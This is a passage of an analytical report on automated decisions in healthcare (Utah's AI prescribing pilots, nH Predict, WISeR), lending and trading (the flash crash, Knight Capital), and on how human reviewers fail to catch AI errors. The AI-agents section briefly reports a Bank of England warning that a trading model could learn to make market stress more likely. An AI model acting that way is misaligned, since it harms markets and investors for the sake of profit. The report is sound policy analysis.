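When doctors disagreed with a renewal, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. They disagreed with referrals when they thought the software had been too cautious. Utah considers excess caution appropriate in a new system and, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, says it is in no hurry to reduce it.

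The doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. The results also include a figure of 97 per cent, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. But the second doctor reviewed only cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. The higher figure does have some justification, because doctors also disagree with each other. The state told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed among themselves.

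The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the number of cases was small. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctors were still approving every renewal, so the lack of reported incidents was expected and does not show what would happen without them. The office also had no robust evidence yet of benefits such as patients missing fewer doses.

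The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose members are doctors and physician assistants, learned of the agreement only after the service had started. In April it recommended suspending the service immediately. It argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, and that patients who miss this review may stay on a poor treatment for years. Doctronic's proposal to the state answered this kind of criticism by pointing out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both can be right if many ordinary renewals lack the review the board describes. A fair test would follow patients whose prescriptions are renewed by the software and patients who get ordinary renewals, including hurried ones, and compare the results.

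The state refused to suspend the service because doctors were still reviewing every case. However, it started an outside evaluation, set up a working group with the board and tightened the requirements on access to health records. It also dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, has warned that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures someone. She also fears that once a state has accepted such products, companies will make large changes to them with less scrutiny than at the start.

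The federal government has done little to stop AI programs from handling prescriptions. In July 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* that state and federal laws technically do not allow this, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more health pilots. August AI will handle prescription renewals, and Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. The third, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its software can choose a drug the patient has never taken. The software scores photographs of the patient's face for acne and picks one of eight creams or gels.

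A doctor reviews prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the software sends the prescription and a doctor reviews it within the week. After that, a doctor checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month. On the levels of automation, the software moves from recommending to acting and then reporting. Most patients in the last stage get a prescription that no clinician reviews.

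Nolla must meet set requirements before it moves to each new stage. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that doctors must agree with at least 95 per cent of the software's prescriptions, and that it must not miss any case in which the drug is unsuitable and a doctor should take over. Doctronic's results would fail a 95 per cent agreement test on one measure (91 per cent) and pass it on another (97 per cent), so the choice of measure could decide whether doctors stay involved. A sample of 100 patients is also too small to rule out rare mistakes. If the software made a dangerous error in 1 case in 100, it would still have about a 37 per cent chance of handling 100 cases without one.

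The dispute over Doctronic made the state more careful with Nolla. The company met with the medical board before launching, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Acne creams are also a cautious choice, since the most likely side effects are redness and peeling.

### Test cases and real patients

Doctronic had supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, whose researchers included the company's founders. The software and the clinicians gave the same main diagnosis in 81 per cent of cases, and their treatment plans were compatible in 99.2 per cent. The pilot's 91 per cent measures agreement on whether to renew a prescription, so the fact that it is lower than 99.2 per cent does not show that the software got worse. The study was weak evidence for the pilot because diagnosing a new complaint and renewing an existing prescription go wrong in different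 ways.

Language models often do better on written cases than in use, because someone has already selected the relevant facts in a written case. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested this in a randomised experiment, published in 2026, in which 1,298 members of the public acted out medical scenarios. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some of the people consulting the models left out important symptoms, and others did not take up a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024 and the participants were not ill, so the gap may differ for current models and real patients.

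Trained clinicians seem to benefit more from the advice. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues at Penda Health and OpenAI reported on 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among these clinicians. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to feel better afterwards, and the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI supplied the model and helped to run the study, but the study is more informative than an exam because it took place in working clinics with ordinary patients.

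In the Nairobi study, a person examined the patient, decided what to write down and could ignore the warning. The study is therefore good evidence for decision support, but almost no evidence for letting a model treat patients alone. In Utah, the software itself gathers information from patients, who may not know which facts matter. The reviewing doctor mostly sees what the software collected, so may not notice a question it failed to ask.

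### nH Predict

Many patients cannot afford care that their insurer refuses to cover, so the insurer's decision can determine whether they get it. In the United States, Medicare insures people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. About half of them choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them.

UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. They allege that the company used the program to cut off care, overriding the patients' doctors and breaking the terms of its insurance policies.

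The company replies that staff use the program only as a guide to what help a patient may need. A spokesperson told Becker's Payer Issues that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT claimed that internal documents set employees a goal of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. If managers held staff to that goal for each patient, the prediction would determine when care ended, whatever the company called it. Staff would have had more room to judge individual cases if managers only compared averages across many patients.

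No court has decided whether the allegations are true. A federal judge in Minnesota let part of the case continue, and on 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested. In August the two sides were still arguing about how to calculate damages and whether the company could add a new defence, as *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows. The documents may show how often employees departed from the prediction and what happened to those who did.

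### WISeR

In the past, traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required doctors to get its approval before a treatment, a step called prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year trial of this called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help review requests for certain services, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, says in its *WISeR Model RFA* that it wants to reduce fraud and care of little value.

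When CMS announced the trial, it promised that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make any final decision to refuse a request. This safeguard requires human judgment where a mistake would hurt the patient most, while still allowing software to speed up approvals. How well it protects patients depends on how long clinicians spend on each refusal and what information they can see.

Critics also worry that the companies' pay depends partly on how much Medicare saves. CMS does not believe this will encourage refusals. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS reasons that the companies have an incentive to decide correctly the first time, and that it will monitor refusals, cut payments to companies that perform badly and remove them if necessary. These safeguards work only if CMS can find wrongful refusals, including those that patients never appeal.

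The evidence on delays is better than the evidence on wrong decisions. The companies are normally supposed to answer within 72 hours, but internal CMS status reports obtained by EFF, a digital rights group, show that they often missed this deadline in the first months. The University of Washington's hospitals reported average waits of 15 to 20 days, compared with 1 day for urgent requests and 3 days for others before the trial. Nearly 100 of their patients were waiting for spinal injections for pain. The hospital figures come from the *WISeR Snapshot Report* by Senator Cantwell's office. They were supplied by the hospitals, which lose income when treatment is delayed.

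Slow answers do not show that the AI judges requests badly, because they could result from faulty websites or too few staff. Assessing its judgement would require the rate of refusals, the reasons for them and the share reversed on appeal. *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, from Becker's Payer Issues, describes a letter in which members of Congress complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data and asked for these figures. They also cited a 2018 government report that 75 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage were overturned. Like the Michigan appeals figure, this figure probably overstates the share of all refusals that were wrong.

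The savings may be small at first. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, from the health policy research group KFF, found that relatively few patients use the services in the trial, and that most of the spending goes on skin substitutes, largely because their prices have risen. Refusing some requests doesn't lower the price of those approved. Congress may also end the trial early, because a ruling by its audit office has made a repeal vote possible, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

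### What happens without a clinician's decision

Some machines treated patients by themselves long before language models existed. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock, and some insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. A doctor chooses the treatment and sets its limits in advance, and the device acts within those limits in response to one or two measurements.

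Eye screening adds a diagnosis to this list. In Europe, one product is also approved to report chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal and its confidence is high. Both systems clear healthy people and pass the others to a specialist, much as American Express's Authorizer's Assistant left the harder referrals to staff.

Prescribing is not yet clearly a decision that systems make autonomously. Utah has permitted it, but in October 2026 Doctronic was still in its first phase and Nolla had only just begun. No court has found that nH Predict decides coverage, and CMS requires that clinicians make any refusals under WISeR.

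Payment could speed up the change. Medicare has mostly paid for clinical software as part of the payment for another service. In July 2026 CMS proposed a separate payment category for it starting in 2027, with 21 billing codes, including eye screening. The law firm Holland & Knight sees a problem with paying per use, because autonomous software costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to run for each additional use. A clinic paid for each use has a reason to test more people, whether or not they need it.

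## How did finance hand over lending and trading decisions?

Lenders and trading firms let software make final decisions well before clinics did. Lenders did this mostly by adjusting the score cutoffs that determined which applications went to an employee. Trading firms did it because nobody can approve orders one by one when a computer sends thousands a second.

### Two cut-offs

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. A developer uses past loans with known outcomes to estimate how strongly facts such as missed payments predict default, then converts those estimates into points. The lender decides which scores lead to approval, which to refusal, and which to review by an underwriter (an employee who judges loan applications).

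Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a month. It refuses applicants who score below 620, approves those above 700 and refers the rest for manual review. Later it moves the two cut-offs to 650 and 670.

| | Cut-offs at 620 and 700 | Cut-offs at 650 and 670 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by software | 200 | 310 |
| Referred to an underwriter | 300 | 60 |
| Approved by software | 500 | 630 |

The software and scores are the same, but people no longer review 240 of the applicants each month. If the two cut-offs meet, people review none of them. Managers at American Express could similarly give the Credit Assistant more authority on a busy day.

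Referring loan applications to human underwriters costs money. *Automated Loan Decisioning*, a page from dotData, which sells automation to lenders, says that most underwriters can handle 80 to 120 applications a month and that underwriting a car loan typically costs US$40 to US$70. If each underwriter handles 100 applications a month, the lender in the example needs three underwriters before the change and less than one afterwards.

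The best single cut-off depends on how much the lender gains from a repaid loan and loses on a default. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $9,000, the lender breaks even on applicants with a 10 per cent chance of default, because 0.9 × $1,000 = 0.1 × $9,000. Lending to riskier applicants would lose money on average, so the lender refuses them, even though most of them would have repaid.

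An outside agency often calculates the credit score. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### Automated mortgages

American mortgage lenders adopted such systems within about ten years. When homeowners rushed to refinance in 1992 and 1993, lenders were overwhelmed, and an approved loan took two months on average to close (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, *Automated Underwriting*, 2003). Research on racial discrimination by lenders also led to calls for more objective decisions.

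Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, released a program called Loan Prospector in 1995, and its competitor Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter at about the same time. For most applications, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution", and a loan marked "caution" needed an underwriter's approval. By 2002 about two thirds of US home mortgages went through these or similar systems, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

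Gates and her co-authors, who worked for Freddie Mac, tested Loan Prospector on nearly 1,000 loans from 1993 and 1994 that Freddie Mac had bought under an affordable housing initiative. They compared the underwriters' ratings with those the 1995 version of the program would have given. Every loan had been made, including those the underwriters rated "caution", so the researchers could see how each turned out.

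| Underwriters' rating | Loan Prospector's rating | Share of loans | Rate of payments 90 days late (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

When the program and the underwriters disagreed, the program was usually right. Loans that the program accepted but the underwriters doubted did as well as loans that both accepted, so the underwriters' ratings added almost nothing. The sample was small and came from one lender, and the company was testing its own product.

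### Did software lend better?

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) studied 140,000 car loan applications randomly assigned to an algorithm or to human underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. They also carried higher interest rates, so some of the lender's gain came from borrowers.

According to the later journal version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable. This casts doubt on the usual division of labour, in which software settles the easy applications and refers the difficult ones to people. In *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization*, Passmore and Sparks (1997) expected automation to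 make low-risk applications cheaper to process, but perhaps not high-risk ones. A lender might therefore save the most money by automating the easy cases but improve its decisions most by automating the hard ones.

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) found that credit scoring raised profits at a large car finance company by roughly $1,000 a loan. About half the benefit came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering more generous loans to safer ones.

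People still have some advantages over automated lending systems. The World Economic Forum (2014) republished an economist's argument that loan officers, despite their biases, added value at a lender whose model used more than 700 facts about each borrower. During the COVID-19 pandemic, default rates on automatically underwritten car loans in the United States worsened relative to those on loans underwritten by people. A model trained on data from normal years could not detect that a steady income had just become uncertain.

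### Who got more credit?

Gates and colleagues applied three versions of Loan Prospector to the same applications from 2002. The 1995 version would have accepted about 52 per cent of applications from low- and moderate-income households and 70 per cent of the others. The 2002 version accepted 83 and 90 per cent respectively, which narrowed the gap from about 19 percentage points to 7. Gates and colleagues also cite earlier Freddie Mac research showing that acceptance rates rose most for minority families.

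Higher acceptance rates show that access to loans improved, but not that all the extra loans were wise. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025) report in *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* that Loan Prospector accepted some borrowers whose debt payments took up as much as 72 per cent of their income, although underwriters' normal limit was 36 per cent. At first these borrowers needed offsetting strengths such as a large down payment, but by 1999 the conditions were much looser.

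Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could separate the effects of automation from those of the change in lending rules because the first version of Desktop Underwriter applied Fannie Mae's existing rules. Lenders that adopted Loan Prospector made 17 per cent more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income. By 2000, house prices had risen by an extra 3.9 per cent where its users' market share was 4.4 percentage points higher. Automation itself saved only about two days per loan. An earlier study by Christopher Foote and colleagues found no effect on house prices, but it did not compare individual lenders in this way.

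Higher prices cancelled out part of the benefit to buyers. Lending and house prices in different places also began to move more closely together, because many lenders used the same rules and received each update at the same time.

The evidence on racial disparities is mixed. Using US mortgage data, Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in 2022 that switching from simpler statistical models to machine learning would benefit Black and Hispanic borrowers less than others. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in 2021 that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, partly because their credit files contain less information, a problem that removing a biased loan officer doesn't fix.

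### The flash crash

The Boden working party's warning about computers all trying to sell at once briefly came true in the United States on 6 May 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC, which regulates futures, and the SEC, which regulates securities such as shares.

Markets were already falling because of the Greek debt crisis when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The price of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used an algorithm that aimed to supply 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), which reprints the summary of the findings, notes that an earlier sale of this size by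 the same company took more than five hours, when it combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time.

The algorithm treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would aim to sell about 900 in the next. Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell quickly and avoid holding much for long. When these firms began trading the contracts with each other, volume rose and the algorithm sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

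In the four and a half minutes to 2:45:27, the contract's price fell by more than 5 per cent. One second later, the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover.

A separate crisis then followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. The pauses made sense for each firm but removed buyers from the market. For some sell orders, the only bids left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, and shares in well-known companies sold for a penny. Other shares sold for $100,000 each. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

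*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Over the four days studied, they and similar intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far fewer than the fund was selling. The systems mostly worked as intended, so testing each one alone would probably not have revealed the danger. The cause is still partly disputed. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, and US authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash.

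### Circuit breakers and limits on orders

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far. American exchanges had used them for the whole market since 1988, but the 2010 fall in prices did not trigger them. In May 2010 the chairman of the SEC described plans for similar pauses in individual shares. The exchanges later added price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent price. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

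These pauses apply to everyone, so they prevent some firms from withdrawing while others keep selling. They also give people time to decide whether a price reflects real news or a fault. An advisory committee thought the five-second stop had worked well but might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker's controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

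### Knight Capital

Knight Capital had been subject to the rule for about a year when a software fault nearly destroyed it. The firm handled around a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how one of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 staff moved the function that signaled to this code that an order was complete, and nobody retested the code.

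In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error in the old function. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders with no working check for when to stop. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

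Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened but could not work out where they came from. Knight had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too. One account filling with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order.

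The SEC concluded that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the event. It fined Knight $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). Finextra reported that investors rescued the firm, which later merged with another trading company.

Limits that depend on someone watching a screen work too slowly for this kind of failure. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a way to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately, usually called a kill switch.

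### Model risk management

Banks also needed a way to find errors that develop slowly, such as a credit score that becomes less accurate as the economy changes. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused models.

It asked banks to have each model validated by people who had not built it. For a credit score, these validators would examine the data and assumptions, test the score on loans that its developers had not used, and compare predicted defaults with actual ones. The bank would keep monitoring the score after introducing it, and would keep an inventory of its models so that if some data proved faulty, it could find every model that used them. Arkansas had nothing like this for its care algorithm, which nobody in the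 responsible department could explain.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they issued jointly. Validation, monitoring and inventories remain, but the text is looser in several ways:

- It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier guidance applied to all banks, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.
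- Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.
- It defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, while the 2011 text referred to adverse consequences in general.
- It excludes simple arithmetic and most software that applies fixed rules.
- It excludes generative AI and AI agents.

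The regulators also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes. Credit scores still count as models under the new guidance.

Excluding arithmetic and fixed rules is reasonable if the aim is to avoid validating every spreadsheet. But a public agency that copied this definition would not have had to validate Robodebt's income averaging, even though that simple arithmetic produced harmful errors.

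### AI agents in banks and payments

Under the guidance, banks decide how to control AI agents as part of their general risk management. Regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including agents, according to KPMG (2026).

Some banks use agents for internal work. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the American bank BNY had "digital employees" with their own logins. Some repaired weaknesses in code, and others checked payment instructions. Each had a human manager and could access only part of the bank's systems.

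Payment firms have begun to let AI agents spend customers' money. In April 2025 Mastercard and Visa announced systems in which an agent receives a substitute card number and buys things within limits set by the cardholder. Such a limit works like a pre-trade control, because the network can refuse a payment before any money moves, but it cannot stop an agent from buying the wrong flight at a price within the limit. These were product announcements, so they show what the companies planned to permit, not how well the agents perform.

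Surveys suggest that banks started cautiously. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported in November 2024 that 75 per cent of the UK financial firms they surveyed used AI. The firms said that 55 per cent of their uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The survey came before most current AI agents, so the share of fully autonomous uses may now be higher.

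The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from large economies, warned the same month that many firms depended on a few AI suppliers and that similar models could lead them to trade in the same direction. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring firms' use of AI. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The flash crash makes these risks plausible, but neither institution reported in these warnings that AI agents had caused such a crisis.

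### Why finance built more controls

One explanation is that the firm pays for its own mistakes and soon finds out about them. Knight lost $460 million in a morning, nearly 40 times its fine. Robodebt's false debts, by contrast, brought money in, and stopping them took years of appeals and litigation.

This explains why trading firms want controls, but Knight did not install them despite having every financial reason to. In October 2011 it had lost almost $7.5 million when a system traded on test data, and it fixed only that fault. Firms also have less reason to prevent other people's losses. Knight's orders moved prices for other investors, and in the flash crash no one firm was responsible for keeping the market stable. Regulators had to require controls to address both problems.

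Lending is a better test, because a lender can err by approving bad loans or by refusing good ones. The earlier lender earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default. Suppose its score underestimates the risk of 100 applicants, so it approves them and 15 default. It loses $50,000, and the loss appears in its accounts over the following months or years. Now suppose the score overestimates the risk of another 100 applicants, so the lender refuses them all, though only 5 would have defaulted. It gives up $50,000 in profit that never appears in its accounts as a loss, and 95 people who would have repaid go without a loan.

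If the explanation is right, lenders should have better controls against bad loans than against wrongful refusals, and the standard methods fit this prediction. Banks compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but refused applicants have no loan to repay or default on. A bank that builds its model only from approved loans may keep refusing the same kind of person without ever getting evidence that it is wrong.

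Freddie Mac's old loans avoid part of this problem because lenders had made them even when underwriters marked them "caution", so their performance could be observed. Underwriters had marked 48.5 per cent of the loans this way, and more than two fifths of these performed as well as the loans that everyone accepted.

Lenders can look for mistaken refusals by checking whether people they refused repaid a loan from someone else, or by approving a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off. The random sample gives better evidence, but the lender has to pay for the extra defaults. A benefit office can check its refusals more cheaply, because entitlement depends mostly on facts that already exist when the office decides. It can reopen a random sample of refusals without waiting to see what the claimants do next.

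## Do human reviewers catch a system's mistakes?

Offices and hospitals that let software propose or make decisions usually rely on human review as a safeguard, as in Utah's prescription pilots and Medicare's WISeR trial. But review sometimes achieves little. In Michigan, 44 per cent of the fraud findings that employees had taken part in were wrong.

A reviewer can fail by letting a wrong decision through or by overturning a correct one. Researchers have mostly studied missed errors, but wrongly overturned decisions can do more damage when nearly all of the system's decisions are right.

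### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms. A person may accept a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, or may overlook a problem because the system gave no warning.

One proposed reason people miss a system's mistakes is workload. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer, manage fuel and watch an automatic engine monitor in a simplified flight simulation. The monitor sometimes failed. People caught about a third of the failures if the monitor's reliability had stayed constant, but about four fifths if it had varied. They did much better when watching the monitor was their only task.

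The difference between constant and varying reliability suggests that reviewers also miss mistakes because they learn to trust a system that is mostly correct. If a system is right 98 times in 100, a thorough check usually finds nothing, so people start to check less carefully. Rare errors are also harder to see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did.

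Disagreeing with the system can also be risky for the reviewer, as the Polish job centre clerks knew. A clerk who follows the computer can put some of the blame for a mistake on it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, calls this kind of distance from a decision a "moral buffer" and argues that it can weaken users' sense of responsibility for harm, especially if they see the system as a legitimate authority. She was writing mainly about military systems.

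The remedy depends on why a reviewer lets a mistake through. Giving a clerk fewer cases helps if she is too busy to check them, but does little if she spots the error and is afraid to say so.

### Wrong suggestions in mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms (breast X-rays) looked, using a standard scale. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

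| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Diagnostic Imaging points out that the study did not test how the radiologists performed without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult to rate.

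A later British study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), made that comparison. Ten readers from the national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial program that marks suspicious areas. The program missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader caught 71 per cent of these unaided, but only 39 per cent with the program. Eye-tracking also showed that readers looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases with the program.

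The program's false alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 cases it marked something as suspicious although the woman did not have cancer. Readers correctly cleared 21 per cent of these cases unaided and 39 per cent with the program. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the program. Only two did so when the program showed three marks with scores between 10 and 35 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

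The kind of mistake a system makes therefore matters. A false alarm directs the reviewer to a particular place, where they can see that nothing is wrong. If the system misses something, the reviewer has to search the whole case with no sign that there is anything to find.

These studies cannot show how often reviewers miss errors in ordinary work, because the researchers included far more errors than a screening clinic would see. The program was wrong in 28 of the 60 British cases, which could make reviewers more suspicious than usual, so they might catch even fewer errors in practice. The studies also do not show that AI makes radiologists worse overall, since a program can improve average accuracy while making its own misses harder to catch. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them from women with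 cancer, and were more accurate on average with AI support.

### Following advice selectively

Reviewers may also follow some advice more readily than other advice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

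In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm's advice no more than the expert's, which gave no evidence of automation bias. This test is narrower than the one in the mammography studies, because people may follow bad advice from both sources. The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result but also showed selective adherence, meaning that people followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype. They were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

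The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. Officials may also have learned from the scandal which answer looked acceptable in a survey. The experiments are therefore evidence of selective adherence among the public, but not among officials.

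Other research has found that officials do use advice selectively. *'Just like I thought'* tested Dutch police officers on a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Such officers might reject a faulty recommendation, but also a correct one that contradicts a prejudice. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail for moderate-risk defendants who were Black than for similar defendants who were white.

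An average catch rate can hide this problem. Suppose reviewers catch 30 per cent of wrong fraud flags overall, but 45 per cent of those on Dutch applicants and 15 per cent of those on foreign applicants. Review then reduces false accusations, but a larger share of the remaining ones fall on foreign applicants than before.

### Are people and AI better together?

An organisation deciding whether to keep a human reviewer needs to know how well the person and the system perform together and how well each performs alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured all three. It reports the results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

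On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One research team had used the same experimental design for several tasks, with equally accurate AI:

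| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI. People who do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, for example, have no good way to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. This is a problem for human review as a safeguard, because organisations have most reason to automate the decisions that software makes better than their staff. In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024) similarly concludes from other research that inexperienced users with an aid can do worse than full automation, while experts gain little from the aid.

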